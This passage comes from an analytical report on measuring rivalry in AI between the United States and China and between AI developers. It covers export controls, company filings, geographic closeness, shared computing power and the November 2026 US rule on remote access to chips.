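There is less evidence from China. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, an order that names no opponent. Policy debates in Beijing are private, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive changes to the rules. Anyone who counted hostile statements would probably find more on the American side even if the two governments were equally hostile.

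Trying to weaken someone else is better evidence of rivalry than trying to get stronger. *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026) defines rivalry as a state prioritizing the weakening of another's capacity to compete over its other interests, with little regard for bargaining. American AI policy includes both kinds of effort. Funding for research and talent would make sense even if China didn't exist, so it is weak evidence of rivalry. Limits on China's access to advanced chips are much stronger evidence.

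### Who appears in export controls

Export controls are harder to fake than a speech because they cost the country that imposes them some sales. They also have specific targets. American controls began with restrictions on particular Chinese firms and later expanded to semiconductors more broadly. Chevalier and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Clayton and Maggiori that used a language model to classify which governments put economic pressure on which foreign targets, and whether they used tariffs, export controls or other tools. The same approach could be used to list who restricts whose access to AI technology.

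Such a list would miss any state that has nothing to withhold, since a country that makes no advanced chips can't restrict their export, however hostile it is. It would also include some friendly countries, since a government may require licences for sales to them if it fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to a rival. Controls also change for reasons other than hostility. The United States and China have remained rivals even though, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

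Export controls can be used to measure rivalry when studying geography or markets, but they are a bad measure for testing whether shared computing power causes rivalry, because they directly reduce how much computing power the two sides share.

### Surveys and company filings

Opinion surveys can show which other countries each country's public fears. But strategic rivalry depends on the views of the people who control foreign policy, who may be more or less hostile than voters. Surveys are probably more useful for studying companies, and the college basketball study offers a model. If staff at ten AI developers rated each of the other nine from 0 to 10, the survey would produce 90 scores, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs.

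The raw scores would need adjusting for how much rivalry each developer feels and attracts in general. Suppose developer A gives B a 9. A gives other developers 5 on average, B receives 7 on average, and the average across all developers is 5. The expected score is 5 + 7 − 5 = 7, so A feels 2 points more rivalry towards B than the averages predict. Closeness between A and B would have to explain those 2 points. The main difficulty is getting employees of secretive companies to answer honestly.

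Company filings are easier to obtain. American companies that sell shares to the public usually describe their main competitors to investors, first in a prospectus and then in annual reports. Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public made this evidence available for one of the leading AI developers. A filing gives only one company's view of a rivalry until the competitor files too.

Being named in a filing is also weak evidence of rivalry. Companies have a legal reason to name every competitor that might hurt them, because investors could later complain about a risk they left out. One remedy is to give less weight to names on long lists, so that a competitor named alone counts as 1 and one of ten counts as 0.1. Even then, companies tend to name whoever sells to the same customers, so the names reflect market overlap. Economists also use the text of filings to measure how similar firms' products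 are, so a study of whether similar products make firms rivals can't use the same filings to measure both.

### Is the race only talk?

Identifying rivals by what leaders and executives say can mislead if they don't mean it. Several scholars think much of the talk about an AI race between the United States and China is insincere. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry and that in the past, groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats.

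Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, warned of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object to the race metaphor, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, review a wider literature and find many ways to challenge the comparison with the Cold War.

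Several of these citations rest on one line of research. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article and is the source of the argument in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. The passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that calls the race a fiction is also his. This doesn't make him wrong, but the sources are less independent than they look.

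The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view, describing two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Späth also thinks the race between the superpowers is real. Some evidence suggests that American officials meant what they said, too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of background conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, all of which came back to China regardless of what officials said in public. If the talk had been only for show, officials would probably have talked about China less in private.

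Much of this dispute is about racing rather than rivalry, and the two governments may still see each other as adversaries even if the critics are right about the race. Under the rule for states, a leader who sincerely believes an exaggerated threat still counts as seeing an enemy. Evidence that leaders don't believe in the threat would undermine the coding. A researcher should therefore give more weight to private statements and actions that require sacrifice than to public speeches, and very little to speeches by companies that want lighter regulation.

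#### The missing mark on research

If rivalry between governments affected AI research, it might show in what scientists publish. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, looked for such an effect in publication records up to 2018, using 64 search terms such as "neural network". American output grew by about 11% a year throughout, while Chinese output grew by about 34% a year until it caught up in 2008–09, and by about 7.5% a year after that.

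They also compared the topics of Chinese and American papers. For each year they took the share of each country's papers on each topic, added up the absolute differences between the two countries and halved the total, which gives 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. During the 2000s, Chinese research looked more like American research of earlier years than like American research of the same year. After 2010 the two mixes moved closer together. No change in the data coincided with the start of a competitive relationship, and the two research communities seemed to develop unaffected by relations between their governments.

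The study has large gaps. It covers only papers in English. A search for "machine learning" in a Chinese database returned 10,733 articles, compared with 4,365 articles with Chinese affiliations in the database that Ish and colleagues used. The study also stops four years before the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. The researchers suggest that private companies' interest in AI could be hiding any effect of national priorities.

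A more basic reason not to measure rivalry by research output is that rivals who watch each other closely may well end up working on the same topics, but so may friends. Similar research is a kind of closeness, so it belongs among the possible causes of rivalry.

### Coding three pairs

The table applies the rule to three pairs. Firms can't threaten each other with force, so for them the test is whether each could seriously damage the other's business. The table includes a row on AI because two states can be general rivals without being rivals in AI.

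| Question | United States–China | United States–UAE | OpenAI–Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does each see the other as an adversary? | Yes | No | OpenAI yes, Anthropic probably |
| Could each seriously harm the other? | Yes, including by force | Only the United States could | Yes, by taking customers |
| Are they in the same league? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has either acted against the other over AI? | Yes, both | No | OpenAI has, on price |
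| Result | Strategic rivals, positional type | Not rivals | Business rivals |

The United States and China are easy to identify as rivals. American chip controls are the clearest hostile act over AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This defensive step is weaker evidence than the chip controls, but it suggests that Beijing sees a threat.

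The United States and the UAE show why a researcher shouldn't rely on one indicator. They have a great deal of contact over AI, since American cloud companies will use the data centres that the UAE is planning. Uncorrected event data can make close partners with heavy news coverage, like these two, look hostile. But the UAE isn't trying to match American AI. In Späth's terms, it is managing its dependence on others, as he thinks every state except the two leaders must.

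OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest pair to code. OpenAI's price cuts are good evidence that it treats Anthropic as a rival, because they single out one opponent. The evidence that Anthropic treats OpenAI as a rival is mostly that its founders left OpenAI, which suggests a grievance but doesn't show how the company sees OpenAI now. A careful coder would record how each company treats the other separately and code the rivalry as mutual only provisionally.

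Companies cut prices where they might lose customers, so a researcher who uses price cuts to identify rivals will tend to find rivalry wherever markets overlap. Evidence from outside the market, such as the staff survey, would be better for testing whether overlapping markets cause rivalry between AI companies.

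## Geographic closeness

Political scientists have studied geography longer than any other possible cause of rivalry. Nearly all their evidence concerns armed conflict between states, and no published study links distance to rivalry in AI between states or firms. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on why neighbours fight, since disputes over land have no obvious counterpart in competition over technology.

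### Why neighbours fight

Reed and Chiba (2010), in *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, compared neighbours with other pairs of states from 1885 to 2000, using 464,953 observations that each covered one pair in one year. They counted two states as neighbours if they shared a land or river border or were less than 400 miles apart by water. Militarised disputes began in 6.3% of the observations of neighbours and 0.16% of the others, so they began about 39 times as often between neighbours.

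Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, used wars between 1816 and 1965 to test seven traits of pairs of states together, including equal power, alliances and lack of democracy. Being neighbours was the most important predictor of war.

In *Why Do Neighbors Fight?*, Vasquez (1995) writes that researchers had long known that neighboring states fight more often than others, but mostly ignored the pattern as trivial because a border seemed only to give states the opportunity to fight. He separates three explanations: how easily states can reach each other (most can't send an army across an ocean), how often they interact, and whether they dispute territory. India and Pakistan, for example, have fought four wars since independence, three of them over Kashmir.

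*International Borders and Conflict Revisited* (Brochmann, Rød and Gleditsch, 2012) found that states with a longer shared border were more likely to have low-intensity conflicts, especially where many people live near it. That looks like an effect of contact, but a long border is also easier to cross with troops and leaves more land to dispute, so it is hard to separate these explanations.

Reed and Chiba tried to separate the causes of disputes between neighbours with a method that economists use to study the wage gap between men and women. Part of that gap comes from differences in traits such as education and experience, and the rest from employers rewarding the same traits differently. For states, Reed and Chiba measured traits such as trade, alliances, the balance of power, the distance between capitals and the years since the last dispute. They estimated that pairs with the traits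 of neighbours would have disputes at a rate of 1.4% a year if they reacted to those traits as distant states do. The actual rate was 0.16% for distant states and 6.3% for neighbours, so differences in traits explain about 20% of the gap. The remaining 80% comes from neighbours reacting differently to the same circumstances. For example, two neighbours of nearly equal strength were about 100 times as likely to have a dispute as two distant states of nearly equal strength.

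That 80% is a remainder, though, so it includes the effect of anything Reed and Chiba didn't measure, such as disputed territory. They suggest that territorial claims may explain why neighbours react as they do. If so, most of the effect of closeness has little to do with AI.

Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006), in *The Death of Distance?*, find that distance still affects disputes and wars in a globalising world, and not only because of territorial disputes. They also find that highly globalised states are as exposed to a hostile neighbourhood as others. Ease of reach and contact therefore probably matter too, and they could affect rivalry over AI wherever it depends on things that a state can seize or bomb.

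### Contests over rank

Colaresi and colleagues examined 173 strategic rivalries from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found that spatial rivalries (over territory) escalate differently from positional ones (over rank). Territory is central to wars between two states, but whether a war draws in many states may depend more on the positional rivalries and alliances around the original quarrel.

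Sakuwa and Thompson (2019), in *On the origins, persistence and termination of spatial and positional rivalries*, found that spatial rivalries tend to form when there is a boundary dispute and to end when it is resolved. Positional rivalries, and those that are both spatial and positional, depend less on boundary disputes.

The United States and China, the leading pair in AI, are positional rivals with no common border, and their capitals are about 6,900 miles apart. Reed and Chiba found that states watch their neighbours closely and respond much less to shifts in power far from home, but the United States has responded to China's progress in AI with years of export controls. Their average result is a poor guide to this pair because the United States and China can reach each other and compete for the same position in the world, while most distant states in the data could do neither.

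Bremer studied wars, so his ranking doesn't show who becomes a rival either. In *Initiating and escalating positional and spatial rivalries* (2008), a chapter of their book, Colaresi and colleagues ask whether the traits of war-prone pairs of states also predict rivalry. They expect the list of traits to need considerable modification, particularly if states can be rivals without having fought.

A researcher could test the effect of distance using only positional rivalries, but there are few of them. Garfinkel and colleagues report that 51 strategic rivalries were active in 2010 and that 55% of them were at least partly spatial. Excluding those leaves 23 pairs of states worldwide. Some of these will be interventionary rivalries, which also typically involve adjacent states.

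Territorial disputes can also result from a contest over rank. Sakuwa and Thompson (2020), in *Regional Power Ascent and Territorial Disputes*, studied when states make new territorial claims. For a state with 10% of its region's military spending, the estimated probability of a new claim in a given year is 3.2%. It rises to 11.6% at 60% of regional spending, then falls to 8.2% at 90%, when the state has less left to gain. They argue that a rising power tries to change the regional order, including its borders, and give China's maritime disputes as an example. Their analysis controls only for the time since independence, so other differences between weak and strong states could explain some of the pattern. But if they are right, a researcher who treats a territorial dispute near a rising power as a cause of rivalry may overstate the effect of geography.

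### Where AI hardware is

The United States and China are far apart, but both care about Taiwan and its chip factories. Taiwan is roughly 100 miles from the Chinese coast and more than 6,000 miles from California. China could therefore attack or blockade the factories from its own territory, while the United States would have to rely on ships and bases in the region.

The usual measures of geographic closeness record only the distance between the two rivals, so they leave out the location of the chip factories in Taiwan. If most advanced chips came from Arizona, the distance between Washington and Beijing would be the same, but a war over Taiwan would threaten the chip supply much less. For rivals like these, researchers should also measure how far each side is from the factories that both depend on.

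Taiwan's status is also a territorial dispute. If Sakuwa and Thompson's finding about boundary disputes applies here, settling the dispute would remove a likely cause of war but would not end the rivalry over rank.

When a developer rents chips in a third country's data centre, distance matters little compared with which governments have power over the data centre. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal from Beijing to a data centre in Malaysia, some 4,350 kilometres away, takes at least 44 milliseconds to go there and back. A chatbot takes longer than that to write a few words, and training a large model takes weeks. The host government, however, can cut off the power or seize the machines, and the country that supplied the chips may attach conditions to their use, as the United States does with its limits on remote access by Chinese companies.

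Rivals have a reason to compete over countries that could host data centres, wherever those countries are. The planned data-centre campus in the United Arab Emirates is far from both Washington and Beijing, but it ties the Emirates to American companies. A Chinese campus there would concern Washington for reasons unrelated to distance. A hostile state close to the campus could also attack it, so hosting data centres may make geographic closeness matter somewhat more in AI again.

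### Developers in the same city

AI developers cluster in a few cities. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is about 35 miles to the south. Moonshot AI and Z.AI are in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, and Mistral is in Paris. Of the 28 possible pairs among these eight companies, five are in the same urban area.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the pair with the best evidence of rivalry, are one of the five close pairs. This single match is weak evidence of a link between closeness and rivalry, because a pair picked at random would be one of the five 18% of the time (5/28). The two companies are also in the same city because Anthropic's founders set up near OpenAI, which they had left. The split may explain both why the companies are close and why they are rivals, in which case closeness itself had no effect on the rivalry.

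#### How closeness could make firms rivals

Geographic closeness most plausibly increases rivalry between AI developers through their staff. An engineer in San Francisco can move from one developer to another without moving house, and California law voids most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor. A developer with competitors nearby therefore risks losing people and what they know, and may have to raise pay whenever a competitor does. Employees of nearby companies also meet socially, so each company learns more about what the other is doing.

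The college basketball study is the most relevant evidence that nearness makes organisations rivals. But AI developers in different countries can compete for the same customers without competing for the same engineers, so any effect of distance on them probably depends on how willing staff are to move. The highest-paid researchers, whom developers most want to keep, may move overseas for the right offer, so distance may matter least in competition for them.

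#### How closeness could make them cooperate

Nearby researchers are more likely to work together. Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Proximity Matters*, studied 45,738 AI publications by 153,720 authors. They measured the distance between authors' institutions, the similarity of their topics and the number of co-authors they shared over three-year periods, then checked which pairs published together in separate two-year periods. All else equal, a 10% increase in distance reduced the chance of a joint publication by 3–7%, depending on which countries they included. Being in different countries reduced it by about another 30%.

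Shared co-authors partly made up for distance, and helped most when two researchers were far apart. Similarity of topic predicted collaboration better than distance did.

Some of the distance effect may come from shared employers. In the Canadian part of the data, three-quarters of collaborations were between authors less than 7 kilometres apart, and many were presumably colleagues at the same university. The study doesn't separate colleagues from people who work nearby, which is the distinction that matters for rivalry between firms. It also ends in 2019, before the leading companies became as secretive as they are now.

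Inventors also cite nearby patents more often. Wilkinson and Arcaute's *Revealing the spatial extent of patent citations in the UK* (2023) traced later citations to patents from 1977 to 2019 whose inventors were all in Britain. It matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same year and technical field that didn't cite the original. If distance made no difference, citing patents and controls would be equally likely to come from near the original.

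Of the citing patents, 2.84% came from the same local area as the patent they cited, compared with 0.37% of the controls. In the full model, which also accounts for distance and a closer match of technology, being in the same local area raised the probability that a patent was a citing one by 21.7 percentage points, from 50% (the share of citing patents in the sample) to roughly 72%. Being in the same region added 10.6 points, and being in the same country 3.6. Patents from 25 to 50 miles away were 8.8 points less likely to be citing ones than those from within 25 miles. The effect of distance levelled off at about 100 miles.

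The effect of distance didn't weaken as communications improved. The penalty for being 50 to 100 miles away was 17.5 points for original patents after 1994, compared with 6.1 points for earlier ones. Patents in information technology showed effects of both distance and local area.

The figure of 21.7 points is large partly because Wilkinson and Arcaute built the sample so that half of it was citing patents. More than 97% of citations still came from outside the local area, and about 90% came from outside the country. Distance had no effect on citations to the most-cited quarter of patents, although being in the same local area still made a citation more likely. Important ideas seem to spread regardless of distance, so a laboratory in Hangzhou probably misses little important work from San Francisco once it is published. Being local may help more with unpublished work, which patents don't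 record.

#### Weighing the two

Neither study measures how friendly the firms are. Two researchers can write a paper together while their employers compete for customers, and an inventor may cite a patent because a competitor owns it. More knowledge passing between nearby firms could even increase rivalry if each sees the other benefiting from its work.

Geographic closeness seems more likely to increase rivalry than cooperation among the leading AI developers, because they compete for a small number of researchers and secrecy limits what those researchers can write together. Among university groups, closeness seems more likely to increase cooperation, because they publish nearly everything and a joint paper benefits both sides. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could do so by combining the staff survey from the previous section with records of staff moves between developers.

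### How to measure distance

The simplest measure is whether two states share a border, and the most common alternative is the distance between their capitals. The table also gives the minimum network delay, calculated as the time a signal would take to travel between the capitals and back through a straight fibre, although real cables take longer routes.

| Pair | Neighbours under the 400-mile rule? | Miles between capitals | Minimum delay (milliseconds) |
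| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States–Canada | Yes | 460 | 7 |
| China–Taiwan | Yes | 1,070 | 17 |
| United States–Russia | Yes | 4,860 | 78 |
| United States–China | No | 6,930 | 111 |

Whether two states share a border depends on how much water the researcher allows between them. Under the 400-mile rule, the United States and Russia are neighbours because Alaska nearly touches Siberia, although hardly anyone lives on either side. The measure also treats a short border in the mountains like a long one through cities, and Brochmann and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters.

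In Toobaee and colleagues' worldwide sample, researchers in countries that share a border were less likely to publish together than researchers in countries that don't, after controlling for distance and the other factors in the model.

**Distance between capitals** can be measured in miles or as the logarithm of miles. Reed and Chiba use the logarithm, so going from 500 to 1,000 miles counts as much as going from 3,500 to 7,000. This suits the study of armies, because an extra 500 miles matters less to an army that already has to cross an ocean. But capitals are a poor guide to where large countries are, and an even worse guide to where AI is developed. Washington, for example, is about 2,400 miles from the laboratories in San Francisco.

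**Distance between sites** is the best measure for firms, but the researcher has to choose the sites. Google's headquarters is in California, while Google DeepMind, which builds its leading models, is based in London. Measuring from London puts Google about 5,300 miles from OpenAI and 210 from Mistral, and cuts the number of same-city pairs among the eight developers from five to three. Firms often register patents at their headquarters, so Wilkinson and Arcaute used the inventors' addresses instead. For AI, the equivalent would be the places where a developer's research staff work, weighted by how many work in each.

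Rivalry can affect where companies locate. A company may open an office in a competitor's city in the hope of hiring its staff, so a study of whether closeness causes rivalry should use locations from before the rivalry began. That isn't possible for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic didn't exist before its founders left OpenAI.

Network delay measures how far apart two places are for someone using a computer remotely. The result depends on which data centre the researcher picks and when the test runs, since connections slow at busy times. A more serious problem is that governments affect the delay. China filters internet traffic that crosses its border, which slows connections to foreign sites, so a long delay between a Chinese city and an American one partly reflects the hostility the researcher is trying to explain.

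## Shared and contested computing power

Two AI developers on opposite sides of the world can depend on the same computing power in four ways, and each should affect rivalry differently.

Two developers may use the same cluster, a group of chips wired together to work on one job. They would then probably compete for time on the chips.

Rivals may rent computing power from the same provider, or one may rent from the other. A customer is vulnerable to its provider, which knows how much computing power the customer uses and can raise the price or let the contract lapse. The customer is more vulnerable when the provider also builds AI. But such a provider earns money from its competitor's growth, so it has some reason to keep the customer.

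States and firms may buy chips, memory or electricity from the same scarce suppliers. This should also make them compete, though usually with every other buyer as well.

A developer may depend on hardware that a rival developer's government can regulate. That government gains leverage, because it can threaten to cut off the supply. If each side has such leverage over the other, both may show restraint, since either can retaliate.

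### Who owns and runs the hardware

The best-known estimates of computing power by country assign each machine to the country where it is located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers, drawn from company announcements and other public sources. Its shares for March 2025 match Späth's, at about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the country shares are broadly representative. If the list covers 15% of capacity and China has 25% of the rest, China's share of the total is about 23.5%.

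Ownership is also concentrated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of global AI computing power. That is more than the 15% estimated for all of China, although the two figures come from different sources. The paper adds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

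A data centre's location doesn't settle who controls it, because a foreign company may run it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment, and identifies each operator. It uses investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
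| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies account for 48% of the value if none of the operators in the "not identified" row is American, but 75% if those operators resemble the identified ones (48/64). The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the current building boom, and Richardson and colleagues say the data probably undercount Chinese operators.

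By 2024, American and Chinese operators seldom worked in the same country. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. In 26 other countries, all the value linked to American or Chinese operators was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. With so little overlap, a contest over host countries would be about winning new ones.

In their 2025 work on "AI compute sovereignty", Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu add a third layer by asking where the data centre is, which country's company runs it, and which country's company designed the chips. Up to three governments may then have some authority over one machine. For example, Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, has rented chips in Malaysian data centres to Chinese customers. Malaysia can regulate the building, Singapore the company, and the United States the chips, because Nvidia, a US company, designed them.

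### Renting from a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies that compete with them. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to use Google's cloud, although Google's Gemini models compete with ChatGPT. In October 2025 Anthropic, which Google partly owns, announced that it would use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also build AI models.

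In each of these six pairs, one firm rents computing power from the other, but none is as clear a rivalry as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't rent from each other. So renting from a competitor doesn't seem to be what makes two AI firms rivals. The evidence is weak, though, because rivalry may keep firms from renting from each other. A developer that regarded Google as its main enemy would probably have rented elsewhere.

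OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from three of the same companies, as the contention explanation would predict. But few companies can rent out clusters large enough for frontier models, so any two large developers are likely to share some suppliers. A better test would be whether, among all pairs of developers, those with the most similar mix of suppliers single each other out as rivals more. Developers don't publish how much they rent from each supplier, so outsiders can't run this test yet.

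Sharing a single cluster causes less rivalry among frontier developers, because a large site can serve one company. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, and the New Carlisle site serves Anthropic. Universities and small companies are more likely to queue for time on the same machine, but they are seldom main rivals in AI development.

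### Scarce suppliers

Nearly every AI developer buys chips from the same few designers, who rely on the same few factories and memory makers. Developers compete for this supply, but that competition does little to explain why particular pairs become rivals.

Suppose ten developers each want 150,000 chips, but the factory can make only a million, so each gets 100,000. If one of them secures 90,000 more, each of the other nine loses 10,000, and all nine have the same complaint against it. Dependence on the same chip supply, like any tie that almost all pairs share, can raise the general level of competition, but it can't explain why a few pairs are stronger rivals than the rest.

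Governments can turn a general shortage of chips into a contest between two states. Since January 2026, US companies that want to sell certain advanced chips to China have had to show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

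Developers compete directly for electricity only when they want connections to the same grid, since a data centre in Texas takes no power away from one in Malaysia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that each year of delay costs about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $441 million. They estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Developers therefore have reason to crowd into the few places that can connect them quickly, where they compete for the same power.

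### Control of a hub as a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how dependence becomes leverage. They argue that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to exercise that authority. It can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect).

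One of their cases is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US government obtained SWIFT records to trace the money behind terrorism. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Advanced chips are central to AI. Nvidia is an American company, and US law also applies to the hardware abroad. A foreign-made chip subject to US controls remains subject to them after it is built into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026). No other government has comparable reach over AI computing power.

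China is itself a hub for rare earths. Chris Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* describes the US and Chinese governments as looking for advantages and weaknesses in each other's supply chains, from chipmaking tools to the minerals inside them.

The idea implies that dependence should matter for rivalry between two states when one has authority over what the other needs. Sharing chips is not enough, since two states that both depend on a third country's hub are merely in the same position.

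### American controls on China since 2022

The United States has extended its controls step by step from chips to their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued most of these rules.

- In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800.
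- In October 2023, BIS tightened both sets of limits. BIS says the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".
- In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).
- In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences for AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced it.
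- In January 2026, the United States opened a route for selling H200 chips, which are good but no longer Nvidia's best. The chips must pass through an American testing laboratory and incur a 25% tariff on the way. Some researchers estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).
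- In May 2026, BIS told exporters that chips going to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence too. Quartz (2026) reports that the requirement dated from 2023, but that Chinese companies may have been getting chips through their subsidiaries without one.

Under those rules, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent one in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS had previously advised that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, because it was a service and no goods or software reached the customer.

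#### How much China gets this way

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China gets about 45% of its computing power from remote access (nearly a quarter) and smuggled chips (a fifth), according to Hindustan Times.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at about a fifth in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and the change came from a new model of Chinese computing power, so such estimates can change a lot even when actual use does not. For the large clusters that can train the most advanced models, ChinaTalk's figure is a third, or the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

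The research group Epoch AI tracks overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants. About 94% of it is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and most of the rest is at a site that the American company Oracle runs on the Indonesian island of Batam. This concentration makes it easy to cut off the tenants' access. In early November 2026, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent.

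Evidence of smuggling comes partly from trade records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records shipping there. Some of that gap has legitimate causes. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of servers going through Indonesia and Malaysia was $350,000–450,000, which suggests AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. For comparison, xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in the world in March 2025, needed about 0.3 gigawatts.

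### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule closes much of the rental gap. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It came into force on 19 November, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

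The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a smaller number for newer chips, about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced models, which implies about 36,000 units per chip.

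A limit of 750 chips is very low for a developer of large models. A month-long training run on the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would take 750 of them about 22 years. The limit also treats data centres that share work as a single data centre, so a Chinese company can't easily stay below it by renting a little in each of many places. Replacing the 1.2 million H100s' worth of rented capacity would take 1,600 separate data centres, each at the limit.

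The rule uses the American hold on chips in both ways Farrell and Newman describe. The licence requirement is a chokepoint. The rule also requires chip suppliers to collect evidence about who owns a data centre's customers, and BIS treats an operator that can't or won't answer as a warning sign. This lets the US government see who rents AI chips worldwide.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

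#### How much it will bite

ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, China's frontier computing power will be set back a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule stops half, the delay will be between five and six months. The estimate covers only hardware. The gap between Chinese and American models is probably narrower, because Chinese developers can learn from American ones by distillation and other means.

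Three gaps could blunt the rule:

- It doesn't cover data centres in the United States itself. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, where American law has the firmest hold on them.
- It exempts systems that only recommend products or content. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs very large recommender systems, so a loose reading of the exemption could let much of that capacity continue.
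- Middlemen may hide who the real customer is. The US government is already investigating Megaspeed over this.

The rule's early effects go beyond its text. Chip sellers have told some cloud companies that they will lose access to advanced chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese customers, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers*. Previously, Nvidia had refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Tencent's president has said its model training will slow. Hindustan Times expects smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI to suffer most, because they have no other business to support them while they wait for chips.

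### Objections to the controls

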